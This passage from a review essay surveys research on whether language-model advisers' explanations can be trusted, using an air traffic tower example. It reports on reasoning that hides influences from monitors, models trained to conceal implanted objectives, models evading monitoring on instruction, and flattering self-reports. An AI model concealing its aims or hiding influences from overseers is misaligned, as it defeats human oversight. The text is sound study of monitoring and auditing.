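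In the main experiment, with a small model called Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor, even though the model needed the reasoning to reach the diagnosis. When Bürger and colleagues added the patient's sex only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, it had about 7% of its usual effect, so most of its influence had passed through the reasoning without being presented as a factor.

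Both sides may be right about different influences. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a factor will show up in the reasoning if the model has to work on it for many steps in a row, whereas a slight bias can affect many steps without being the subject of any of them. In the tower, the reasoning would probably show the calculation of a 15-aircraft sequence but might not show a slight preference for the largest airline. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) supports a compatible conclusion mathematically, showing that even when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning may not contain what a monitor is looking for.

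Their experiments covered harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. A model that listed every fact as influential would also get a perfect score, but its list would not help a controller with five seconds. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also defends written reasoning, arguing that it can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Every usable explanation leaves something out, but a controller has good reason to call one misleading if it omits an influence that would have changed her decision.

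Written reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. If an airport's supplier moves to a newer model, the advice could therefore improve while the reasons given for it become less reliable.

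*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, such as whether the model writes out its reasoning at all. A buyer could ask for these indicators at every update and repeat the hint tests with tower data.

### What models know about their own habits

Some experiments suggest that language models have knowledge of themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure computer code that could afterwards state, "The code I write is insecure." *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced this self-knowledge with a very small change to a model, but found that it was specific to the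 subject of the training.

A model's self-reports can change when further training changes its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to make them behave harmfully, and then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.

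To report its strategic goal accurately, an adviser needs a different kind of self-knowledge, about what it tends to do across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. In one test, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in on each subject. They compared the predictions with the measured rates, and also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the actual pattern perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all.

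| What the model received | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide than either, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The newest models in the study did not report on themselves significantly better than the smaller ones.

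This result doesn't contradict Betley and colleagues, whose models reported a single behaviour that training had just instilled. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report a property of one answer because the computation that produced the answer contains that property. No single computation contains a habit that spans hundreds of situations. If they are right, a language-model adviser would report its strategic goal less reliably than its tactical one.

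If the supervisor asked the adviser how often it delays small aircraft to save airliners' slots, its answer would probably describe what people expect of a sensible adviser. She could count the cases in the log instead. Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model's past results to the model itself and to a separate model acting as an analyst. The analyst predicted the model's behaviour better than the model did (0.28 against 0.19), so the useful information was in the record.

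### Hidden aims and trained confessions

Direct questions fail when a model has been trained not to answer them. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by auditing a model with a concealed objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and has been further trained not to reveal it.

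An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The investigator did best, at 58%, with a tool that had the model continue many fragments of plain text outside the usual chat format, a method Marks and colleagues had used in a simpler form. The investigator succeeded much less often with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations than with those that had learned it from documents describing it.

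Nobody is likely to train a tower adviser to conceal its aims, so these models are a severe test. Before the extra training, many readily described their behaviour when asked. An adviser could still learn an unintended habit, such as agreeing with whichever controller is on duty, and an investigator of this kind could look for it before the adviser enters service.

Optimists also hope to check a model's account against its internal representations, the numbers it computes as it works. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several tools that read or alter these numbers. The tools raised the average success rate of audits from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On harder models, they often didn't help or made the results worse. Internal representations may become a second source of evidence, but an airport couldn't yet rely on them to confirm why an adviser recommended a swap.

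Training a model to report its own failures is closer to practical use. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions", in which the model follows its main answer with a separate statement about whether it misbehaved, for example by departing from its instructions. OpenAI rewards the statement only for honesty, so confessing doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. The method had a low rate of missed misbehaviour. In related work by Li and colleagues, models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more likely to admit hidden aims.

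Confessions would probably suit the supervisor better than the controller. Suppose an adviser departs from its instructions in 20 of 1,000 recommendations. If it confesses to 18 of these and wrongly confesses in 5% of the other 980 cases, it produces 67 confessions, of which only 18 are true. A supervisor would gladly review 67 recommendations instead of 1,000, but a controller who saw the same confessions during a rush would learn to ignore them. A model also can't confess to using an old slot time if nothing in its data shows that the time is old.

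### Which parts of an explanation a tower can check

Much of a layered explanation needn't depend on the model's honesty. A language-model adviser gets most of its facts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs for data or calculations, and the software can record each one. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a language model acts as the pilot who monitors the aircraft in a simulated cockpit, and it can read or change the aircraft's systems only through tools. The simulator records every action and the resulting state of the cockpit. If the model's explanation includes a check the model never made, the record shows the claim is false.

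| What the adviser tells the controller | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The slot expires at 14:10, received 14:02" | Compare it with the data log | Whether the slot affected the advice |
| "I checked both taxi times" | Look for the tool calls | Whether the results affected the advice |
| "Both aircraft away 70 seconds sooner" | Repeat the calculation | Whether saving time was the reason |
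| "I also considered your order" | Look for a calculation of that order | Whether the model weighed it seriously |
| "The aim is to save the slot" | Rerun the case without the slot | Whether other aims also played a part |
| "I am keeping the afternoon on schedule" | Compare months of recommendations | Whether this was the aim of this particular swap |

The checks become slower and less conclusive further down the table. Software can confirm a slot time before the explanation reaches the screen. Rerunning a case takes longer, and engineers need many runs to draw a conclusion because a language model can answer differently each time. Only the supervisor can check the strategic goal, long after the swap and only as a general pattern.

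A designer can use this difference to divide the writing between the software and the language model. The software could copy the slot time and its age directly from the log, leaving the model to write only the words around them. It could also block any claim that the model checked something if there is no matching tool call. The screen could mark the remaining statements as the model's own account. This would show the controller which lines she can rely on when she has time to read only one, though it wouldn't make the marked statements true.

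An optimiser could also choose the order, with the language model only putting its objective and calculations into words. Engineers could then compare the model's wording with the known objective. The model might still overstate that objective, turning "finish this list as early as possible" into "keep the afternoon on schedule". Fixed templates would be safer for the controller's headline. The language model would be more useful for answering follow-up questions in quiet periods, when she has time to question its answers.

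### Trials with people at work

The largest trials of language-model advisers come from medicine, and they mostly measure the quality of decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, studied AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes and warns them of possible errors. The study compared 39,849 patient visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

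*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers in Kenya in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference could have been due to chance. Failures were rare, so even a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

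In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final notes. The tool also removed all the risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters. The model rarely invented facts (3.4% of encounters), so checking its facts against records would have caught only some of the harmful advice.

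Other trials with doctors have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised ones. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In another, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI help, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Another 2026 paper is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

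There is less evidence from faster-paced work. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) found that a language model's support made people more efficient in a simulated search-and-rescue task, but they did not save significantly more victims. Changes in their pupils suggested that following the advice took extra mental effort. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), which adjusts cockpit guidance to the pilot's workload, used a language model only to choose the form of each instruction and adapt wording the designers had already written, so the model had little room to invent a reason.

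None of these results shows whether the models' stated reasons were true, or whether false reasons misled people. A trial could test both by planting an influence, as in the hint test, and comparing operators who see the model's own account with operators who see only the parts that software has confirmed.

Staff in security operations centres, who watch computer networks for attacks, may already have found a sensible use for language models. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. They mostly asked for help interpreting raw technical data and improving their wording, and they made the decisions themselves. An analyst who asks what a line of data means can check the answer against the data. Even so, the 25 security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) raised overreliance as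 a central concern.
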